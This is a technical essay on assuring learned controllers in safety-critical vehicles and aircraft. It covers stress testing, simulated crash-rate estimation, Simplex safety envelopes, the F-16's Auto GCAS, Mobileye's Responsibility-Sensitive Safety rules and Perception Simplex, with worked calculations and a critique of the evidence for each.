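Adaptive stress testing is an older method that searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances in the simulator and receives a higher reward when it causes a failure with more probable disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the FAA was then developing to replace TCAS. The agent searched for encounters between two or three aircraft that ended in a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as passing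 within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The testers also compared ACAS X with TCAS and reported their results to the development team. The method suits this work because engineers can examine each failure it finds, even without a failure rate.

A recent test on a commercial system shows that a directed search can find failures that random sampling misses. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the driving software of Torc Robotics, a developer of autonomous trucks. A car cut in ahead of the truck while simulated sensor noise shifted the car's apparent position. Monte Carlo simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs over 26 hours, while a trained stress-testing agent caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. However, the agent used rather improbable noise, and this kind of search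 tends to repeat similar failures. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but with much more probable noise. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked in time, so the researchers attributed only the other five to the planner.

None of these percentages is the truck's failure rate, because both methods deliberately search for collisions. The Monte Carlo result is evidence about that rate, but by the 3/n rule it only supports an upper bound of 0.15% per cut-in under the assumed noise.

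### Estimating a crash rate in simulated traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to estimate crash rates as well as find crashes. Their method learns when to make the surrounding traffic behave dangerously. Sun, Yan and colleagues built the method into an open-source traffic simulator and report in *TeraSim* (2025) that the method makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

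Sun and colleagues used TeraSim to test the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system. From about 6,000 test episodes, they found a rate of 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. They put the rate for an average human driver at 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, over 2,000 times lower.

The simulator gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so the result leaves out crashes caused by perception errors such as a missed pedestrian. A crash in TeraSim also need not be mainly Autoware's fault. In one demonstration, Autoware stopped for a car that cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. Sun and colleagues give no margin of error and do not compare the crash rate with Autoware's record on real roads. The result is good evidence of weaknesses in the planner, but much weaker evidence that a real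 Autoware car would crash every 240 miles.

### Results in the 2022 review

Meltz and Guterman ran the ground-vehicle tests cited in the 2022 review by Silva Neto and colleagues, combining simulation with physical runs. The review's wording is ambiguous, but if its figure of nearly 1% is the share of scenarios that ended in a collision, the vehicle collided about once every 10 kilometres, given runs of 100 metres. Meltz and Guterman regarded such tests as only a starting point for assurance.

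The group that claimed 90% coverage of safety-critical tests also reported 99% less effort. The approach is useful for finding faults, but the missing 10% could contain the failures that matter most. Another group tested a heartbeat classifier on recorded heartbeats without rigorously defining safety requirements, so its accuracy figures could not show whether the classifier was safe enough for diagnosis. In an earlier review of tests for automated vehicles, Tahir and Alexander judged most of the studies to be of low quality.

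Silva Neto and colleagues also object that the survey by Corso and colleagues does not explain how to assure the AI tools that guide the search. Engineers can rerun and check any failure that a tool finds, so the objection matters much more when the tool finds nothing or when its surrogate supplies the failure probability.

### The assumed conditions and the simulator

All of these estimates depend on assumptions about how often each condition occurs. Suppose a runway detector fails on every approach steeper than 4.5 degrees and on no others. If approach angles have a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, as Moss and colleagues assumed, the detector fails on 0.135% of approaches. If the real standard deviation is 0.75, the same detector fails on 2.3%, which is 17 times as many.

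The simulator can be wrong too. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera on one approach in 100, the detector misses the runway in a tenth of those cases, and the simulator does not reproduce the glare. That would raise the real failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, from the original 0.135% to 0.235%. More simulated runs would make the wrong estimate more precise without revealing either mistake.

Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends largely on the assumed conditions, and recommend learning them from flight data. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, criticise simulation studies for not specifying systematically which cases to test and in what proportions. They propose a structured description of the operational design domain that includes the probabilities of its features. Formal confidence statements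 also depend on the assumed conditions. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026), for instance, calculates whether a finite set of simulated landings justifies approving a controller, but only for an assumed distribution of operating conditions.

Developers can validate a simulation against real data, but they have done this only in part. TeraSim models ordinary traffic on recorded driving and adjusts the frequency of dangerous behaviour to match real crash statistics. This makes the traffic more realistic, but because the simulator is adjusted to fit those statistics, matching them does not independently test its predictions. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues suggested flying a representative set of the safe test points and comparing the results with the simulation, but they did not report doing so. Such flights would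 also leave the simulation unchecked in dangerous conditions.

Warner and colleagues tried to avoid measuring real sensor noise by assuming an upper limit on it. They argue that a truck whose sensor noise stays within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model treats errors at successive moments as independent, while a real sensor might overestimate the distance to a car for several seconds. Such a persistent error could be more dangerous than the model predicts, even if it is small.

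The simulator's estimate for rare failures is hard to validate directly, because confirming a rate below 10⁻⁶ per landing would take about three million real landings without a failure. Developers can more easily compare common events, such as how often the detector misses a runway in real and simulated images of the same approach. Good agreement would make the simulator more credible, but its estimate for rare failures would still be an extrapolation.

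## Safety envelopes: the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

After testing, developers usually have a controller that works well most of the time, but they cannot measure its failure rate precisely enough to trust it fully. A safety envelope lets them use the controller anyway, because the case for safety then depends mainly on a simple component that keeps the system within set limits. The US Air Force has used one such system for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

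### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS has the same basic structure as the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. An unproven controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system because it performs best. A backup controller, which may simply brake to a stop, performs less well, but engineers can prove what it will do, at least within a mathematical model of the system. A run-time monitor checks the system's state many times a second and switches control to the backup when a set condition is met.

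The switching condition depends on the safe set, which contains every state from which the backup can still prevent harm. Many states outside this set involve no harm yet. For example, an undamaged aircraft 100 metres above the ground may be diving too fast for any manoeuvre to save it. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the aircraft is still in the safe set.

To avoid this, the monitor has to look ahead. Suppose the system is in a state x inside the safe set and the unproven controller proposes an action u. The monitor predicts the state x′ that u would produce by the next check. If x′ is also in the safe set, the monitor allows u, since the backup could still recover the system from x′. If x′ is outside the safe set, the backup takes over while the system is still in x. As long as the predictions and the safe set are correct, the system never reaches a state from which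 the backup cannot recover it.

This argument holds however the unproven controller behaves, even if it is badly trained or under an attacker's control. But the monitor and the backup must keep working when that controller fails. Nesti and colleagues therefore run the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on the same chip, so that a fault or intrusion on the network's side cannot stop the monitor.

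Engineers can rarely calculate the safe set exactly, so they use a smaller region they can prove is safe. The smaller this region is compared with the true safe set, the more often the monitor takes over unnecessarily.

### Control barrier functions

A switch between two controllers is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction, in which a filter changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In every control period, the filter finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

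dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge, so h never becomes negative.

For a robot that must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and can change its speed instantly, h = d − 1, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at no more than d − 1 metres per second. At a distance of 3 metres, the filter reduces a requested speed of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a request for 1.5 m/s unchanged. A real robot needs time to brake, so h must also depend on its speed.

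Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list several drawbacks in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Finding a valid h for a complicated system with limited actuators is still an open problem. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period, which may take too long or have no solution. Near the edge of the safe set, the correction can turn on and off rapidly, which makes the controls chatter and wears out the actuators. Jäger and colleagues use these drawbacks to argue for Simplex, but a Simplex monitor can also switch back and forth. Designers usually prevent this by returning control only once the system is well inside the safe set.

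### How Auto GCAS works

On an F-16, the pilot takes the place of the unproven controller, and an automatic recovery manoeuvre is the backup. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines precise navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with the terrain ahead. Air Force Reserve Command says the recovery is triggered the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

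A simplified calculation gives the height needed to recover from a dive. In a 5 g pull-up, about 1 g offsets gravity and the other 4 g bend the flight path into an arc of radius r = v²/(4g), where v is the speed. An aircraft diving at angle θ loses r(1 − cos θ) of height before it is level. At 200 m/s, r is about 1,020 metres, so recovering from a 30-degree dive takes about 137 metres of height.

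Any delay adds to this. The aircraft descends at 200 × sin 30° = 100 m/s, so it loses another 50 metres if it spends half a second rolling upright. The recovery would then have to begin at least 187 metres above the ground, even with a perfect map.

The required height grows with the square of the speed and with the steepness of the dive. In a 60-degree dive at 300 m/s, the pull-up alone takes about 1,150 metres. A fixed minimum altitude would be a poor envelope for a fighter, because 200 metres would be far too low for that dive and 1,200 metres would rule out low-level flying.

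Designers also need a margin for errors in the map, the navigation data and the prediction, but a large margin causes unnecessary activations. Suppose a pilot in the 30-degree dive plans to pull up at 250 metres. With a 50-metre margin added to the 137 metres, Auto GCAS would not activate until 187 metres, so the pilot would pull up first. With a 150-metre margin, it would take over at 287 metres, while the pilot still had the dive under control.

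The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere with the pilot's flying, and their third that it prevent ground collisions. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* explains that the system does nothing if it cannot establish with confidence that there is danger and that acting would help. The paper also warns that repeated nuisance activations could distract or disorient pilots. Pilots may also turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, so the designers accepted that it would miss some dangerous situations.

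### The record in service

The final flight tests, which ended in 2010, produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure rate below about 0.18% per activation, but only for conditions like those of the tests. The Air Force began using the system operationally in 2014 and had it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016.

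The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the laboratory and NASA, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Each count has one more pilot than aircraft because one jet had two people on board. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one early case the aircraft recovered just over 500 feet above the ground.

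Each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time. This judgement is easiest to accept when the pilot was unconscious, as a student pilot was after a hard turn in May 2016. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he recalls waking to his instructor's call to recover. The system had already begun the recovery by then. Earlier F-16s had six different warning systems, but none could help a pilot who was unable to respond.

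In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, or flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The recorded saves alone cannot confirm that figure because they leave out cases in which the system failed or did not activate.

The FAA VAIL project also says that the F-16 has had no accidents of this type since the system was introduced. That claim depends partly on how investigators classify accidents, since they may record a crash by a disoriented pilot under a different heading. F-16s have continued to hit the ground, and Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes a fatal night flight in Michigan in December 2020. Shortly after take-off, the aircraft's GPS data degraded, and the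 pilot tried to realign the navigation system in flight. In December 2023, another F-16 crashed near Kunsan in South Korea after losing its main flight and navigation instruments in bad weather. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* traces the instrument loss to a failure of the combined GPS and inertial navigation unit.

These facts do not establish whether Auto GCAS was available in either crash. But the system needs good navigation data to locate the aircraft on the terrain map, and a pilot flying at night or in cloud also depends on instruments, so the same fault can disorient the pilot and disable the protection. Multiplying the probability of a pilot error by the probability of an Auto GCAS failure would underestimate the risk, just as it does for separately written programs that fail together.

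The Air Force is still extending the system. Lockheed Martin expects it to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16 version is being upgraded.

All of this evidence comes from aircraft flown by human pilots rather than learned controllers. It shows that an automatic backup can take control in time and hand it back safely in a fleet whose pilots rarely need it. After a recovery, a trained pilot usually understands what happened and flies on. A faulty learned controller might dive again at once, or operate close to the limit all the time.

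### Learned controllers under a monitor

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions to bound the behaviour of any complex function that developers cannot fully assure by conventional means. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the standard to aircraft systems in general. The standard sets out the architecture, but developers still have to show that their own monitor and recovery functions are adequate.

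The closest counterpart to Auto GCAS for a learned pilot is the set of automatic limits, called safety trips, on the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified to test experimental controllers. If the aircraft exceeds a limit, for example by manoeuvring too hard, the system disconnects the experimental controller and returns control to a safety pilot using conventional flight controls. Because this backup is partly human, nobody can prove what it will do in the way Simplex requires.

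Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in 2023 one flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) notes that the missile was simulated. The limits made it acceptable to try these agents in a real aircraft. But flights on which nobody had to intervene are much weaker evidence that the limits would stop a bad agent than they are evidence about the agents flown.

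In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan and colleagues had earlier tested the monitor more directly, though only in simulation. They applied the design to an artificial pancreas, in which a neural network controlled a simulated patient's insulin pump. The backup took over when the network's dose might have let blood sugar fall too low. The researchers also used these interventions to retrain the network while it was in use, so that it would propose fewer unsafe doses.

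The first real hardware Nesti and colleagues tested was a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. A small neural network with 769 parameters controlled the motor, with a conventional controller as the backup. The monitor calculated an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. Control passed to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over and restored its balance.

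The monitor in this experiment checked only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting future states, but they left this out to save computing time. They considered this acceptable because their estimate of the safe set was much smaller than the real one and no problem had appeared in their tests. This is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it replaces the proof with test results. In 10,000 samples, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also switches to the backup when the network's output is late.

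Their second system was a wheeled rover driving down a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest obstacles, and the backup reduced the permitted speed in steps as the rover got closer to them, ending in a full stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds requested by the neural network, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

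Jäger and colleagues show how a proof can fail on real hardware. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They calculated the safe sets of its backup controllers in advance, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. They then simulated 4,000 runs in which a fault reversed the steering for three seconds. Predicting just one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in every run.

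With the same prediction time, the physical robot strayed as far as 11.4 metres from the path. The mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A longer prediction time made the monitor switch earlier and left more room for these errors, as the following table shows for tests on circular tracks.

| Prediction time | Largest deviation from the path | Interventions in which the robot broke the 1-metre limit |
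|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 27 of 48 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 36 of 58 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 3 of 129 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0 of 70 |

The researchers had to find an adequate prediction time by experiment, so the proof alone no longer guaranteed the robot's safety. By the 3/n rule, 70 interventions without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4% per intervention.

They then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, drive the robot along an urban test track. They set the prediction time to 0.6 seconds, between 0.5, which had sometimes failed, and 0.75, which had not. In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from the path, and the monitor intervened briefly about once per run. This is encouraging, but three interventions are very little evidence of how reliably the monitor can contain this network.

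### Lost performance, missing boundaries and reliance on the backup

A common objection to safety envelopes is that they take away the performance for which developers chose a learned controller. In the simulations by Jäger and colleagues, the monitor with a single backup took over at an average deviation of about 0.4 metres, although 1 metre was permitted. The robot needed much of the remaining distance because it kept drifting before the backup could turn it around. Combining a faster backup with a slower one that had a larger safe set raised the average only to 0.44 metres.

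How much a safety envelope interferes with normal operation depends mainly on how often the controller gets close to the limit. Auto GCAS rarely interferes because it waits until the last moment and pilots seldom dive that low. Interference was a bigger problem for the rover. Its corridor was only about two metres wide, and full-width safety zones at the sides would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues narrowed these zones, partly because the network could not normally request more than 1 m/s. The side protection therefore depended on a speed limit inside the part of the system they had declared untrustworthy, and their simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not hit anything in that test, but relying on this limit weakened the argument for its safety.

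A second difficulty, which Silva Neto and colleagues raise in the 2022 review, is defining the envelope. Ground collision is an unusually easy case because the terrain hardly moves, engineers know the aircraft's dynamics well, and a single manoeuvre works in most situations. On a city street, a car has to allow for what other people may do next, and stopping can itself be dangerous. Designers can reply that an envelope need not cover every hazard to be useful, and Auto GCAS is not designed to prevent engine failures or collisions with other aircraft. But an envelope then supports a claim about only one hazard, and developers need other evidence for the rest.

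The monitor also needs reliable information about the surroundings. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pre-trained models. They warn that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later safety checks use. Nesti and colleagues avoided this by giving their monitor only laser distances, which it could process without a neural network.

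Finally, a learned controller may come to rely on the backup. If a network trains with the monitor switched on and is rewarded only for completing the task, training does little to discourage it from approaching the limit, because the backup prevents the crash. Frequent activations then raise the risk even if the backup is good. If the backup fails once in 10,000 activations, a controller that needs it once in 1,000 hours causes 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, while one that needs it every hour causes 10⁻⁴.

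Developers can discourage this by penalising interventions during training, or by retraining the network on them as Phan and colleagues did. They can also train the network without the backup. The rover's network learned in a simulator that penalised collisions, and the delivery robot's learned from a human driver, so neither had a backup to exploit. After release, developers can monitor how often the backup takes over, since a rising rate would show that the controller is getting worse even if nobody has been hurt.

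## Safety envelopes in traffic: the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules

Auto GCAS only has to avoid terrain, whereas a car has to avoid other road users. On a busy motorway, no manoeuvre by the car can guarantee that surrounding cars will not hit it. A safety envelope for traffic therefore has to include assumptions about what other people will do.

Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed such an envelope in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They set out to define in formulas what a careful driver must do, and to prove that no crash can happen if everyone does it. They called the envelope Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS.

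"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules as an alternative to proving safety by test driving. The paper sets a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a thousandth of its figure for human drivers, and calculates that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving after every change to the planning software. It also argues against relying on simulation, because a simulator that accurately predicts one version's crash rate may be wrong about the next.

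### What a careful driver must do

RSS is based on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce it to five rules for drivers:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way when another road user fails to yield.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
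- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns these rules into mathematics by defining a safe distance along the lane and another across it. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when both distances are too short. Cars driving side by side, for instance, are too close along the lane, but they are safe if the gap between them is wide enough. When a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a "proper response". This usually means braking if the cars were in line, or stopping any sideways movement towards the other car if they were side by side.

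A learned planner can propose any action, and a simple check limits the car's acceleration in dangerous situations. Otherwise, the rules do not prescribe how the car chooses its route or speed. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS as originally a "safety seal" for the decisions of self-driving cars, and adapts it to automatic braking in cars with human drivers.

### The following distance

The best-known formula gives the minimum gap between a car and the one ahead:

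d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or more, while the front car brakes at b_max or less. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.

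The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car stops within 25 metres. The gap must be about 43 metres, or just over two seconds at 20 m/s.

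The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 63 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more instead of 4 | 24 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

If the rear car keeps a gap of 43 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than the assumed maximum, b_max, the rear car can hit it at about 23 km/h. A higher b_max would prevent this crash but lengthen the gap in ordinary traffic. At the extreme, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic flow. They want regulators to choose the values, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

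### What the proof covers

The proof for following another car has two steps. The first shows that the formula gives a long enough gap. The front car is assumed to brake harder than the rear car, so once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it from falling below zero at the end. This step requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. If the two values in the example were swapped, the formula would give a gap of zero, although the rear car would need about 2.4 metres.

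The second step extends this to a whole journey. The car starts at a safe distance, and a crash can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. From that moment, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument applies to each later dangerous situation.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects. They treat road users in pairs. In ordinary lanes, each nearby vehicle limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car follows the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation short even in dense traffic, since the car does not have to consider every combination of what the other vehicles might do.

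RSS rules out all crashes only if everyone follows the rules. If only the self-driving car follows them, it can still avoid hitting the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. It may still be in crashes that other people cause, and for those RSS guarantees only that the self-driving car is not responsible, because it made the proper response.

Under RSS, a car can harm someone without being responsible for the crash. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light beside a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may continue at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them but is not responsible under RSS. A cautious human driver might have slowed down on seeing a child at the kerb. Waymo's crash statistics include crashes regardless of fault and would count this one, so a car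 could follow RSS perfectly and still have a poor injury record.

Another gap concerns stopped vehicles. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers on motorways often follow more closely than that. RSS allows this because it lets drivers assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, the driver behind may be unable to stop, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it may then be unclear who is responsible.

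### Formal checks, tests and IEEE 2846

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original RSS rules are equations of motion rather than statements in a formal logic, so nobody can systematically derive their consequences. It supplies a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The researchers proved that the rules prevent collisions along the lane. They then translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and used monitors to measure how well simulated cars matched the model.

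Such work makes a mathematical mistake less likely, but it cannot show how real drivers behave. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, cites one study that calibrated the rules on recordings of everyday driving and another that applied them to NHTSA's typical pre-crash situations. Recordings can help engineers choose a realistic b_max, but the proof assumes that the driver ahead never exceeds it, and no finite set of recordings can establish that.

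Silva Neto and colleagues describe a study in which Kuutti and colleagues tested a different envelope, designed to prevent front collisions, in simulation. They put the same non-learned limits around two neural networks that controlled a car, a deep one and a deliberately weaker one with fewer layers. The limits prevented unsafe situations with both networks but intervened more often with the weaker one. This is good evidence that an envelope can compensate for a poor controller in simulation.

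In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include for a set of common traffic situations, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. The standard does not set numerical values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers can both follow it while their cars keep quite different distances.

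### The hazard has to be perceived

All of these rules take the positions and speeds of other road users as given. In most self-driving cars, these values come at least partly from a learned component. Suppose the car ahead in the earlier example is travelling at 18 m/s, but the perception system reports 20 m/s. The safe gap is 48 metres, but the envelope enforces only 43. If the perception system misses the car, the envelope cannot calculate a gap for it.

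An error that looks minor in an accuracy test can also change the correct response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If the vehicle is in the same lane, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s². If the vehicle is beside the road, the car does not need to brake hard. A position error of 5 metres is only about 3% of the distance but enough to confuse the two cases. They therefore propose measuring sideways positions relative to the lanes.

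To deal with missed objects, they rely on at least two independent sensing subsystems that can each detect every object. They claim that this reduces the data needed to support the target from 10⁹ hours of driving to about 10⁵ recorded hours. The reduction depends on the subsystems rarely failing together. Butler and Finelli found the same assumption difficult to confirm for separately written programs.

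The 2022 review by Silva Neto and colleagues also describes this problem in a mobile robot arm that works alongside people. According to the review, Machin and colleagues developed a method for translating safety requirements into logical rules that a monitor can enforce, and tried it on the robot. For some requirements, the robot had no observable data from which to build a rule. In physical tests, the envelopes that the method generated still allowed the robot to violate some requirements. The study does not mention whether the robot used AI, so these failures may be unrelated to learning. Shafaei and colleagues suggested deriving envelopes for vehicles from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a domain and how they relate, but reported no practical results.

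### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the vehicle did not detect a truck or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. The reports describe what the systems did and don't necessarily identify the cause of each crash, but the pattern suggests that a safety envelope for cars should guard first against missed obstacles.

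The Simplex architecture pairs an unproven controller with a simple backup, and Perception Simplex applies this design to perception. The ordinary driving software, including its neural networks, drives the car. A separate safety layer searches for obstacles with an older, non-learned algorithm called Depth Clustering. The algorithm uses distances measured by a LiDAR, a rotating laser scanner, to separate points on the ground from points on obstacles, then groups the obstacle points into objects. If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the driving software has missed and the car might hit, it brakes the car to a stop.

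The safety layer detects obstacles without classifying them, because the car can avoid a collision without identifying what is in the way. A change in classification like the one in the fourth crash therefore could not make the safety layer discard an obstacle. Leaving out classification also makes the algorithm simple enough to analyse. It processed a scan of about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one processor core of a small embedded computer.

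From the geometry of the laser beams, Bansal and colleagues derived a condition under which the algorithm always detects an obstacle. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. This determines how fast the car may safely drive. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, for instance, the car is certain to detect an obstacle 60 centimetres high from 50 metres away. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², it can stop within that distance from about 65 km/h. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the distance falls to 20 metres and the speed limit to about 39 km/h.

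The guarantee holds however badly the neural network performs, provided that the sensors, brakes and communication between the layers work and the obstacles are stationary or moving away. In *Synergistic Simplex*, a later paper from the same group, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue that this covers motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, but acknowledge that crossing road users remain an open problem. The motorway claim seems too generous, because a car that cuts in from the next lane can suddenly appear within the stopping distance. RSS covers moving traffic but assumes that the car perceives it correctly, so neither proof covers a pedestrian who walks into the road unnoticed by the neural network.

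### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex also stops too often. Its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely beside the car's path. In the 2026 paper, the two layers exchange information to reduce these stops.

When the safety layer finds a missed obstacle, it first sends the obstacle's position to the planner, which produces a new plan. The safety layer checks that plan and brakes only if it is still unsafe. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the car only carries out plans that the safety layer has approved.

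The safety layer also uses the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle, although designers of safety systems normally forbid this flow of information. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores any others.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if the borrowed information and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The safety layer still catches every obstacle it caught before, as long as lane detection works. If lane detection fails as well, the safety layer may assign an obstacle in the car's own lane to the next lane and not brake for it.

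The paper compares the designs when both functions have failed. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error by itself makes the car behave unsafely, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe behaviour is then:

- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety layer
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
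- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues describe Synergistic Simplex as marginally riskier than Perception Simplex, but the difference depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. If f₁ is 0.1 and both f₂ and f₃ are 0.5, the three results are 55%, 10% (Perception Simplex) and 32.5% (Synergistic Simplex), so Synergistic Simplex has more than three times the risk of Perception Simplex.

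How often both functions fail together therefore matters a great deal. The researchers treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. In their test system, however, a single neural network produced both from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or an unfamiliar road surface could easily make both fail at once. The researchers reply, correctly, that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe because it may drift into oncoming traffic, but Perception Simplex would still have braked for the obstacle.

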